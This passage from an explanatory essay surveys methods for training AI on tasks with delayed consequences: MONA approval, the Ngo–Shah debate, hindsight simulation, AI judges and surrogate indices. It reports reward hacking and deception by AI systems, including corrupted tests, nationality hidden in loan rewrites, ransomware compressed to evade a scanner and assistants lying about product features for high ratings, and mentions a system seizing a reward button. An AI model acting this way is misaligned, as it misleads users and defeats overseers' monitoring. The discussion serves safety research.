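Making approval depend more on what the system goes on to achieve tends to raise the measured reward and weaken the protection. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from later outcomes, and multi-step reward hacking returned even though training still optimised each step only for its own reward. The sensor example shows why. If the officials add the year-two score to their year-one rating, the clustered sensors get 15 and the others 11, the same as in ordinary training.

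Waiting for the real result is too slow when effects are ten years away, so only predictions and simulations remain. The safest options depend entirely on the evaluator's foresight, which MONA doesn't improve. If the officials don't know that neglected drains ruin streets, they will approve of postponing the work, and training will teach the system to postpone it.

Poor foresight can still help, as it did in choosing among 100 road plans. In the earlier choice between resurfacing the centre (plan A) and doing the drains first (plan B), officials who foresaw only a tenth of A's later disadvantage of 35 would estimate it at 3.5. That is still more than A's early lead of 3, so their approval would correctly favour B. Approval is most useful when the late effects are large and at least roughly predictable.

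### Misleading steps and good moves nobody foresees

MONA can't prevent a trick that fits into a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could look at its own tests and write a program that lists the expected answers. It sometimes did this, although a penalty for long programs made it not worth doing. A chatbot flattering its user is another single-step trick. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for an evaluator to judge accurately and too small for the system to do unacceptable damage. They acknowledge that nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

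Short steps help only if a harmful strategy looks bad, or at least useless, at some step. Each year's decision to put off the drains might look reasonable given that year's budget. MONA also doesn't rule out long-term plans that a model makes for other reasons, such as a character it acquired in earlier training.

The main drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that its evaluators can't foresee. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. An evaluator approving one move at a time would probably have rejected it. AlphaGo could learn such moves safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Where the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward,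 and people may be unable to tell which.

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA agents could still outperform people, for instance by working faster or by explaining a new idea well enough for evaluators to see its merits. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. They expect this to get harder, partly because training against a monitor can teach a system to evade it. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. Ordinary training could then teach the agent to compress the code so the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code would bring no extra approval, so training would give the agent no incentive to do it.

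One critic doubted that the AI systems used for safety research in the near future will have such hidden long-term problems, and thought developers should work on other precautions first. One of MONA's developers answered with an example in which the harm appears late. A coding agent learns to leave out checks for errors because its programs then run faster. The errors show up months later in real use, and everyone blames them on the difficulty of anticipating everything. A company could discover the cause by training another agent with MONA and finding that fewer later bugs trace back to its code. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, which would test MONA against late effects much better than the grid or the programming problems do.

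### Ngo's objections and Shah's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against short-sighted training in 2020, mainly because it requires the evaluator, instead of the AI system, to predict an action's results. If an agent sends an email, an evaluator who gives approval has to decide immediately whether the email was a good one, whereas ordinary training can reward the agent when a helpful answer arrives. Similarly, a short program can determine who won a game of Go, but someone approving AlphaGo's moves would have to understand the point of each one. Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades, and that evaluators would need to be more intelligent than the systems they train.

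Ngo also argued that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. To predict what a far-sighted evaluator will approve of, a system benefits from thinking far ahead itself. He supported this with a mathematical equivalence. For any approval function M, an ordinary reward that leads to the same best behaviour is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next situation)

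Suppose a job takes two years, γ is 1, and the last year's reward equals its approval. Repairing drains first earns an approval of 8, and the best choice the next year earns 6. Resurfacing first earns 7, and the best choice after it earns 3. The equivalent first-year rewards are 8 − 6 = 2 for drains and 7 − 3 = 4 for resurfacing. Ordinary training adds up the rewards from both years, which gives 2 + 6 = 8 for repairing drains first and 4 + 3 = 7 for resurfacing first. Repairing drains first therefore scores one point higher under both approval training and ordinary training, and understanding what drains do helps under both.

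Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence fails if the system can tamper with its training. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, rewards a system for early steps that let it raise its later rewards. Ngo expected this to matter little, because a system is unlikely to break into its own training code by accident. The later experiments with tests and the camera weaken that argument somewhat, since ordinary training did teach both agents to corrupt the measurement of their work. But the designers had made this easy, and rewriting training code would be much harder.

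Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that short-sighted training probably won't produce short-sighted thinking, and did not count such thinking among the training's main benefits. He also agreed that approval is a handicap wherever people can specify the right reward. On the burden of prediction, he replied that someone has to predict the long-term effects, because nobody can wait a century to give feedback on one action. If the AI system makes the prediction, people have to trust it to choose what they would consider good. Shah preferred to have people make the prediction, with AI help.

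This reply works well for the road plan. Ngo granted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades has to include predictions, whatever the training method. His objection is much stronger for the email, whose answer arrives the next day, and for software that people can test within a week.

Shah argued for approval on the grounds that small errors in it are less dangerous than small errors in a reward. A system rewarded for collecting berries might seize power to get more of them, but an evaluator who saw it trying would disapprove. Ngo answered that an evaluator who notices the attempt could just as well penalize it through an ordinary reward. He added that an evaluator who approves of whatever leads to more berries will also approve of gaining power.

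Shah and Ngo agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Shah thought that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb and predict consequences only when something is new. For example, a road engineer may insist on repairing the drains before the surface without forecasting the road's condition in year seven. The rule is based on the results of many earlier roads, so approval that follows it can be better than approval based on the engineer's own forecast. Ngo was thinking of systems that find new strategies, for which there are no such rules. Shah expected evaluators to keep up by using AI assistance to become more capable than the system in training.

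Shah had also suggested letting the system finish a sequence of actions and only then giving approval for each one. Ngo replied that this would restore the incentive for multi-step manipulation, because an evaluator misled by the end of the sequence would also approve of the steps that led there. Farquhar and colleagues' experiment fits his argument, since reward hacking returned when approval was based on outcomes. Letting evaluators look at results would leave them less to predict, but developers therefore can't easily do this without losing some of the protection.

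### AI judges and long sequences of actions

A system that takes millions of steps needs more approvals than people can give, so developers would probably leave many of them to AI judges. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests such judges with a benchmark called Plan-RewardBench. Each of its 1,171 questions shows two records of an agent working on the same request, including the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The judge has to pick the better record. Some tasks require complex planning, while others test whether the agent recovers from errors, refuses harmful requests or recognises that its tools can't help.

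The best of the judges, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On the harder planning tasks with several rounds of conversation, it scored 69% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell more steeply for judges that read both records together than for models that scored each record separately, probably because the judges had to read twice as much at once.

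An agent would learn bad habits from some of the mistakes. When a user changed the request halfway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that had completed the original plan. They also rewarded agents for using tools unnecessarily and for repeating a failed action unchanged.

Wang and colleagues chose pairs that are hard to tell apart, so judges would probably do better on ordinary work. The benchmark also has few very long inputs (the average record in every category was under 7,000 tokens), and the judges it tested are older than the best models of late 2026. AI judges supplied most of the answers treated as correct, although two people who checked 291 pairs agreed well with each other.

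The decline with length supports MONA's approach of judging short steps. But a judge of one step may still need to read everything that came before it, for instance to know that the user has changed the request. The judges in Plan-RewardBench also had the advantage of seeing how each sequence of actions turned out, which approval doesn't allow.

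## Showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge

When advice has late effects, an evaluator can't see the results yet, but a model can simulate plausible ones. *Hindsight feedback* is a judgment made after seeing an action's results, whether real or simulated. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed training AI systems on feedback based on simulated results, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

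### How RLHS works

For a shopping assistant, one round goes as follows:

1. The assistant answers a customer's questions about three products.
2. The customer, played by a language model, buys one of them or leaves.
3. A *world model*, which predicts what happens next given a situation and an action, generates the result, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needs.
4. The evaluator sees this result and then judges the advice.

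The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF, where the evaluator gives the rating right after the customer's decision and has to guess how the purchase will turn out.

Let m be the assistant's advice, a the decision it leads to, and U(s, a) how useful that decision is if the facts are s. After reading the advice, the customer has beliefs b(m) about the facts. The world model has beliefs w. The two kinds of feedback then estimate different averages:

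Foresight value = average of U(s, a), with s drawn from b(m)

Hindsight value = average of U(s, a), with s drawn from w

Advice affects both values through the decision a. It also affects the foresight value through b(m), so an assistant can raise that value either by helping the customer choose well or by making the customer too optimistic. Liang and colleagues remove the incentive for false optimism by keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The assistant then can't change w, and can raise the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a decision that the world model predicts will go well.

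U can also add up discounted results over several steps. If the simulation stops after N steps, Liang and colleagues show that the effects it leaves out can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most γ^(N+1)·R/(1−γ), where R is the difference between the best and worst possible rewards in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF, and falls to about 3.1 for N = 10 and 0.4 for N = 30. These limits assume that what the simulation shows is correct.

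### The television example

In the shopping task, a customer's utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest product with that feature divided by the price the customer paid. One customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture).

| Television | Price | 8K resolution | Utility if bought |
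|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438/1,860 ≈ 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1 |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings said B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. An assistant trained with simulated hindsight recommended C.

The incentive to lie is greatest when no product is suitable. An honest assistant says so, and the customer leaves with a utility of 0. Suppose a dishonest one makes the customer 95% sure that B has 8K resolution. The customer then expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 and gives a good rating, although the true utility is −1. A rating given after the customer has seen the picture would be much lower. In an example from Liang and colleagues, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

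### What training on each kind of feedback produced

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Feedback in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
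| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, with the assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback earned nearly perfect ratings, but its advice was worse than none. Customers who buy nothing get a utility of 0, while this assistant's customers averaged −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. Ratings rose and utility fell during training. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the assistants recommended restaurants and online courses.

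The effect extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF on the shopping task and 0.50 after RLHS on the same task.

Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants with 200 people. Each participant needed a product with a specific feature, talked to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

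| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who used the RLHF assistant would have done better on average by leaving the shop. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good, because those ratings were almost identical. Immediate ratings tended to be higher when true utility was higher for the RLHS assistant, but there was no detectable relationship for the RLHF assistant.

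This is good evidence that early ratings can hide harmful advice, but the outcome was much easier to simulate than most late effects. Each participant made a single purchase in one of ten scenarios, and the product data already contained the answer when the assistant spoke. An evaluator with access to that data could have caught the lie without a simulation, whereas no such data exists for the state of the roads in year seven.

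The feedback used in training also came from an AI system instead of people. To check it, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to compare two assistants in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the AI judge every time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

### When the simulated result is wrong

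The damage from a wrong simulation depends on the kind of error. Suppose the world model reports the opposite of the true result 20% of the time, regardless of the advice. A purchase worth 1 will then seem worth 0.6 on average, and one worth −1 will seem worth −0.6. The better purchase still has the higher average, so random errors mostly mean that training needs more examples.

Liang and colleagues argue that an assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it tells the customer. They are right that the assistant can't influence the errors this way, but it can still learn which decisions the world model overrates and recommend those.

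In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a simulated web shop, then replayed its purchases in the program that the simulation imitates. After 30 rounds of training, the simulator wrongly reported success in 37 of 1,024 attempts. After 75 rounds, it wrongly reported success in 131, while wrong reports of failure stayed between 8 and 12. The agent was probably learning to make purchases that only the simulator accepted, although a more capable agent may also complete more purchases that the simulator could wrongly score as successful.

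Real results helped to correct this. Agents trained only in the simulator met every requirement in 56.5% of test tasks, compared with 63.5% for agents trained only in the real program. Three mixed schedules that began with the real program reached 64.5% to 68.5%. With 200 test tasks, their lead over training only in the real program could be chance, but they used fewer real runs. Mao and colleagues also found that when developers could check only a quarter of the groups of attempts, choosing those where a correction would change training most gave a success rate of 61.0%, compared with 53.5% for random checks. Developers can check simulated results quickly in a web shop, but a city would have to wait seven years to check a simulated year seven.

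An error that the assistant and the world model share is harder to notice. If both underestimate how fast water damages streets built on clay, the assistant will recommend postponing the drains and the world model will show the officials streets in good condition in year seven. Some developers already take this risk to save time. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses the same underlying model to propose research solutions and to predict how well they would do, and the predictions replace actual runs as the reward. RLHS worked almost as well when the assistant's own model simulated the results, but this is weak reassurance for road plans, because a television's resolution is a simple fact that leaves little room for shared misconceptions.

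Training on a judge's comparisons can also make an accurate world model less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) starts with a model that predicts the possible results of pushing an object and misestimates the probability of a hazard by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons, a kind of feedback common in RLHF, moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto results that never occur. A planner using the model then rejected safe pushes. Training on outcomes instead kept the misplaced probability to 1.4 points or less.

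Finally, the simulation may leave out information the evaluator needs. In one failure case reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. The simulated result showed that the racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain, even though the utility was only 770/950, or about 0.81. The customer would have noticed the loss only if the simulation had also shown the other dishwasher's features and price. A road simulator could likewise show streets in perfect condition but omit the flooded basements next to them.

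Road plans pose a further difficulty because the simulator needs the AI system's plan as input. In the shopping task, the world model needs only a record of which product the customer bought, so developers can withhold everything the assistant said. For a road plan, the city can withhold the system's arguments and enter only the streets, dates and budgets. This would stop the system from winning approval with a persuasive summary, but the system could still propose plans that exploit mistakes in the simulator.

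### Simulating people and societies

RLHS has to predict both how users respond to advice and what their decisions lead to. Researchers have found that simulated users tend to be more agreeable than real ones.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. The model imitated eventual buyers well, but people who never paid showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and only 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. Telling the model that it could lose interest reduced the average error but mostly shifted the error to the people who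 did buy. A developer who trained a sales assistant on simulated customers like these would overestimate how well pressure works.

Better models may not solve this. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models become more capable, which seems likely for physical results. However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer service tasks and found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. Simulated users also gave overly positive ratings, with GPT-5.1's overall scores too high by 18% of the scale. A partial remedy is to combine simulators that make different mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) takes a first step by trying this with pairs of simulated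 users.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious system, which simulates what advice does to society over days, months and years. A language model lists events that could follow from an answer, then events that could follow from those, and labels each with a likelihood, a severity and a time frame. It then describes how the affected groups would fare, and the assistant uses these descriptions to rewrite its answer. The researchers also trained models on the rewritten answers. On 100 requests chosen to test for indirect harm, the method identified harmful requests over 20% better than the alternatives.

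These results provide little evidence about whether the predicted events would happen. Annotators labelled the requests by judging whether a chain of consequences made sense, and another language model judged most of the rewritten answers. Sun and colleagues compared a prediction with history only once, using a request modelled on Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests. The assistant first explained how to build the software, but after the simulation predicted investigations and public anger, it advised against building it. The researchers removed names and dates from the request, but a model trained long after the scandal could still have recognised the case. Of the simulator's mistakes they examined, 71.6% were causal, meaning that one event did not properly follow from another. Causal mistakes are especially harmful because the method depends on predicting what an answer would cause.

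Simulated experiments on social media offer a somewhat better test. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 AI agents feeds of real posts and tried several ways of getting them to engage with news. Adding news posts increased engagement, as in an earlier study of people, and the effect was similar in size relative to the amount of news added. But the human study measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted actions such as likes and reposts. The largest simulated effect, for which the human study has no comparable result, came from moving two news posts to the top of the feed. This raised the share of the agents' actions that involved news from 1.1% to 40.8%.

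Even a simulation that matches one experiment may fail elsewhere. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that small choices in building a simulation can grow through repeated interactions into large differences in the outcome. A city could repeat its simulation with different models, instructions and starting conditions, and distrust any ranking of plans that keeps changing. A stable ranking could still be wrong. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) points out that ordinary tests of predictive accuracy don't work for policy simulations, because nobody observes what would have happened under a different policy.

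### The disagreement with MONA

Liang and colleagues designed RLHS to let evaluators see results before they judge, while MONA depends on evaluators judging without seeing results. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, accept that RLHS targets a problem MONA leaves unsolved, single-step tricks such as flattery. But they object that rewarding results can teach a system to manipulate those results over several steps.

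Their evidence is the experiment in which reward hacking returned once approval depended on outcomes. A language model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. In one version, a fixed model made the decision, and the researchers rewarded the rewriting step if that decision was correct. The system learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewritten applications, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

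The customer in RLHS has the same role as the fixed model in this experiment. The assistant writes text, someone else acts on it, and the result determines the reward. An assistant could therefore learn to word its advice so that people make decisions that score well for reasons the developers would reject. This did no harm in the television example because the score measured what the customer wanted, but it would if the simulation showed only a flawed measurement. For example, officials who saw next year's simulated sensor readings would prefer to cluster the sensors in the city centre.

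Each method therefore helps in a case where the other fails. An evaluator who believes the lie about the television will approve of it, so MONA would reinforce the lie, whereas hindsight simulation exposes it. In the sensor example, hindsight simulation could reward the trick, while MONA removes the incentive to prepare for it. Farquhar and colleagues think that foresight feedback, combined with other ways of catching single-step tricks, will be safer for systems far more capable than people. Their argument is strongest for agents that can affect how people measure the agents' work. For a chatbot that gives one piece of advice about a simple purchase, the evidence favours hindsight simulation.

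Using each step's simulated result as MONA's approval would probably bring back multi-step reward hacking, as in the loan experiment. Using results to improve the evaluators' judgment in general would be safer. Officials could study real and simulated results of many earlier plans, then judge a new step without seeing a simulation of its own result. They could still learn the wrong lesson from a bad simulator, but the system would no longer gain directly from manipulating the result of the step they are judging.

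Heath's learned approval for the camera game is an early version of this idea, but the agents trained with it rarely completed the task. It also needed examples of the trick, so a developer had to recognise the trick first. Nobody appears to have tested the combination on a task whose real consequences arrive months or years later.

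## Delaying the reward, or replacing the outcome with an early indicator

A developer can avoid forecasts and simulations by withholding the reward until the consequences appear. The city would follow the road plan for ten years, and the training algorithm would then receive a reward based on the state of the roads. This reward would reflect the late effects that the officials could only guess at, but the system would learn very slowly.

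### What waiting costs a learner

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round builds on the ones before it. A system that needs 1,000 rounds would train for about six weeks if each reward took an hour to arrive, and for 19 years if each took a week. Running more attempts at once gives more data per round but doesn't make the rounds shorter. If the results of a city plan take ten years to appear, the system has to wait ten years before using them to improve its next plans, even if 1,000 cities each follow a different plan.

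Meanwhile, the system keeps acting on its old policy. If it tends to postpone drainage work, it will recommend postponing it to every city that asks in the next seven years. When the streets fail, the developer, like the officials, may be unable to tell whether the plan caused the failure.

Theorists measure such costs with *regret*, the total reward from making the best single choice every time minus the reward the learner actually earned. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied how delay increases it. If results are random but the odds stay the same, a learner can achieve

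expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + sum of Δᵢ·Gᵢ

where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best option on average, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results for option i that are outstanding at the same time.

Suppose a city uses one of two sealants for each repair and learns the result 99 repairs later. If the worse sealant is worth 0.2 less per repair, the delay adds at most 0.2 × 99 ≈ 20 to the regret. This limit is the same for 1,000 repairs and 100,000, so the average added regret per repair shrinks as the city makes more repairs.

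Delay is more costly if conditions can change in any way, even as if an opponent were choosing them. The limit is then

expected regret with delay ≤ (G + 1)·f(n/(G + 1))

where n is the number of decisions, G the expected maximum number of outstanding results, and f(n) the limit on regret without delay. If f(n) is √n, 10,000 repairs have a limit of 100 without delay and 100 × √100 = 1,000 with a delay of 99 repairs. The algorithm in effect runs 100 separate learners that take turns, so each learns from only 100 repairs.

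These results assume that the learner knows which decision produced each result. The more favourable formula also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, but in practice it often does. For example, a bad sealant may fail in its first winter, while it takes ten years to confirm that a good one lasts. The early results would then make both sealants look worse than they are. Joulani and colleagues prove that the extra loss from delay is unavoidable only where the learner sees how every option would have done.

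The formula is useful only if the learner makes many more decisions than it has results pending at any one time. A city that adopts one road plan every ten years makes very few decisions. If the developer replaces the system before any results arrive, the system learns nothing from them.

### Carlsmith and Byrnes on very long tasks

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith notes that a business strategy eventually makes money or doesn't. But training on such distant results can take a long time because some steps must happen one after another, and completed examples can be scarce. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to try to find better ways to evaluate work, which could also help people evaluate AI systems' alignment research.

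Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people eventually notice most failures. If a company hires a bad head of marketing, it will see that it isn't getting new customers. He also pointed out that people went to the moon without first training on moon landings, so an AI system might pursue a distant goal without training on tasks that long.

In one example, someone gives an AI system $100,000 and promises to press a reward button after withdrawing $1 billion from the same account. The person then waits another year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes or other "funny business". With this arrangement, the person doesn't need to be good at judging business plans.

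Carlsmith is discussing training, where a system may need many rewards to acquire a skill, while the reward in Byrnes's example works more like a promised payment. A system that can already plan for years and wants someone to press the button has a reason to work well from the start, even if it receives only one reward. Serial time is then much less of an obstacle, but the system must already have the long-term skill that training was supposed to provide.

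Byrnes doesn't consider this arrangement safe. He assumes for the example that the system cannot steal the button or brainwash its owner, and he expects such systems to be profitable only until they take over. The wait must also be long enough for the failure to appear. A road plan whose streets fail in year seven would still pass one extra year of checks. Byrnes makes an exception for work such as bridge design, where failure comes late and is catastrophic. His argument is much stronger for a marketing campaign or an app, whose problems usually appear within months.

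### Deferred pay and reclaimed bonuses

Banks also try to make employees care about later results. They may delay part of a bonus for years, cancel it if losses appear before payment (*malus*), or reclaim it afterwards (*clawback*).

Delay can weaken good incentives as well as bad ones. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid loan officers in India under different schemes while they made 14,675 decisions on real loan applications. Strong rewards for good loans, combined with penalties for defaults, raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size compared with weak rewards for good loans. Rewarding the number of loans reduced it by up to 5%. When the researchers postponed payment by three months, officers put 5% to 14% less effort into screening applications, but rewarding the number of loans also did less harm.

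This drawback may not apply to AI training. The discount factor γ applies per step within an episode, not per calendar day, so a developer can store a record of the episode, wait a year, and then apply the full reward. The loss of motivation is more relevant to Byrnes's example, where the system has to care about a distant reward while it works.

The threat of losing a bonus, known as malus, also reduces risk-taking more under some pay schemes than others. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which malus reduced risk-taking, but less so when the bonus depended on reaching a target. In an experiment with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus was much less effective when pay depended on beating peers. People took less risk when their bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss.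 A developer who rewards only the best of several AI systems might similarly encourage them to take more risk.

Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* finds some evidence, in data from six large UK banks, that rules on deferring bonuses increased bankers' total pay. One possible reason is that banks had to compensate staff for the wait. British regulators have since decided to cut the minimum deferral for senior bankers to four years, according to Freshfields' *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses* (2025). For some senior managers it had been seven years, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. If the officials' bonuses depended on the roads, a four-year deferral would end three years before the outer streets failed.

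### Building a surrogate index

A developer who can't wait for an action's outcome can replace it with an *early indicator*, a quantity measured soon after the action. For example, cancer researchers use tumour size in place of survival, and social media companies use engagement in place of long-term use.

One indicator rarely captures everything that matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the late outcome. For the decision to postpone drainage work, the method would go as follows:

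1. The city collects records of older streets, with soil moisture and cracking after one year and whether each street failed by year seven. The records don't need to show whether the city had postponed the drains.
2. It fits a model that predicts failure from the early measures. Suppose each extra percentage point of moisture raises the predicted chance of failure by 2 percentage points, and each extra metre of cracks per 100 metres of road raises it by 0.5.
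3. It postpones drainage on a randomly chosen half of the outer streets. After a year, these streets have 3 points more moisture but 4 metres fewer cracks, because the city spent the money on resurfacing them.
4. It applies the model to both groups and compares the average predictions. The difference is 2 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = 4 percentage points.

The city can therefore estimate in year one that postponing the drains will cause an extra 4% of these streets to fail by year seven. If it had looked only at cracks, it would have expected 2% fewer failures.

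The main assumption is *surrogacy*, which means that once we know the early measures, also knowing whether the city postponed the drains doesn't help us predict failure. This requires the action to affect the late outcome only through the early measures. If postponement also lets tree roots damage the pipes, and neither moisture nor cracking reflects this, the estimate will be too low.

A hidden common cause can also violate surrogacy. Clay soil may cause both early cracks and later failure. If the records don't include soil type, the model will overestimate both the harm cracks do and the benefit of filling them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such causes can lead to a *surrogate paradox*, in which an action improves the early measure but makes the late outcome worse.

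The method also assumes *comparability*, meaning that the early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the old records and the new trial. The city cannot test surrogacy or comparability with these data, because the old records don't include the action and the trial doesn't yet include the late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy fails and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

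### The test on job-training data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, the trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers then tried to estimate this effect using only early results from Riverside. They built the index from records of 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had taken part in the programme there. The table compares two estimates of the nine-year effect on employment, in percentage points. The simple estimate assumes that the average effect so far will last.

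| Quarters of early results | Simple estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came very close to the true effect of 6.4, while the simple estimate was almost twice as high. The programme's benefits were large at first but later faded. The records from other places helped correct for this because they showed how well early work and earnings predicted later employment.

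This is encouraging evidence that an index can save years of waiting. But the researchers could tell only in hindsight that six quarters were enough, and someone who had stopped after one quarter would have badly underestimated the effect. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, so the researchers had already observed a sixth of the outcome.

Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of early results, they found no sign that surrogacy failed for employment. Comparability failed, but Riverside differed from the other places by only about one percentage point. They suggest building a library of indices that have worked across several programmes, so later researchers don't have to choose the early measures from scratch.

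Other programmes may be harder to predict. In the long-run development trials described earlier, the method underestimated benefits on average, and the size of the error did not depend on how accurately the early measures predicted the outcome in past data. An index that predicts well on past data may therefore still give a wrong estimate of a new action's effect.

### Heart drugs that improved the indicator and increased deaths

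In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs could suppress these beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) recounts that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, and that many thought it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo in a trial.

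The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack also prevent deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and found that they suppressed the extra beats in 75%. Only these patients entered the main comparison, so everyone in it had responded well by the early indicator. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial.

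The extra beats predicted death, but that didn't mean suppressing them would prevent it. DeMets explains in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* that a good indicator must predict the outcome and also capture all of the treatment's effects on it. The heart drugs evidently had harmful effects that even a more precise count of extra beats would have missed.

Early indicators can still be useful despite the CAST result. NIH notes that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also reduce strokes and heart attacks. The CAST result also may not apply to everyone with heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended it too far beyond the high-risk heart attack survivors in the trial. Still, the trial is strong evidence that an indicator can predict an outcome well, respond to treatment as hoped, and yet mislead doctors about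 whether the treatment helps.

### When a system optimises the indicator

An AI system rewarded for improving an indicator may find ways to improve it that don't help the outcome, even if the indicator was reliable before. This differs from the case of the heart drugs, which nobody designed to mislead the people counting heartbeats.

Suppose each unit of money spent on drains raises both a street's crack score and its late value by 1. Each unit spent on sealing cracks just before the inspection raises the score by 3 but adds no late value. In the old records, nobody sealed cracks to raise the score, so the score predicted late value perfectly. With a budget of 10, spending everything on drains gives a score of 10 and a late value of 10. A system that maximises the score will spend everything on sealing, which gives a score of 30 and a late value of 0, although the model built from the old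 records would predict a late value of 30.

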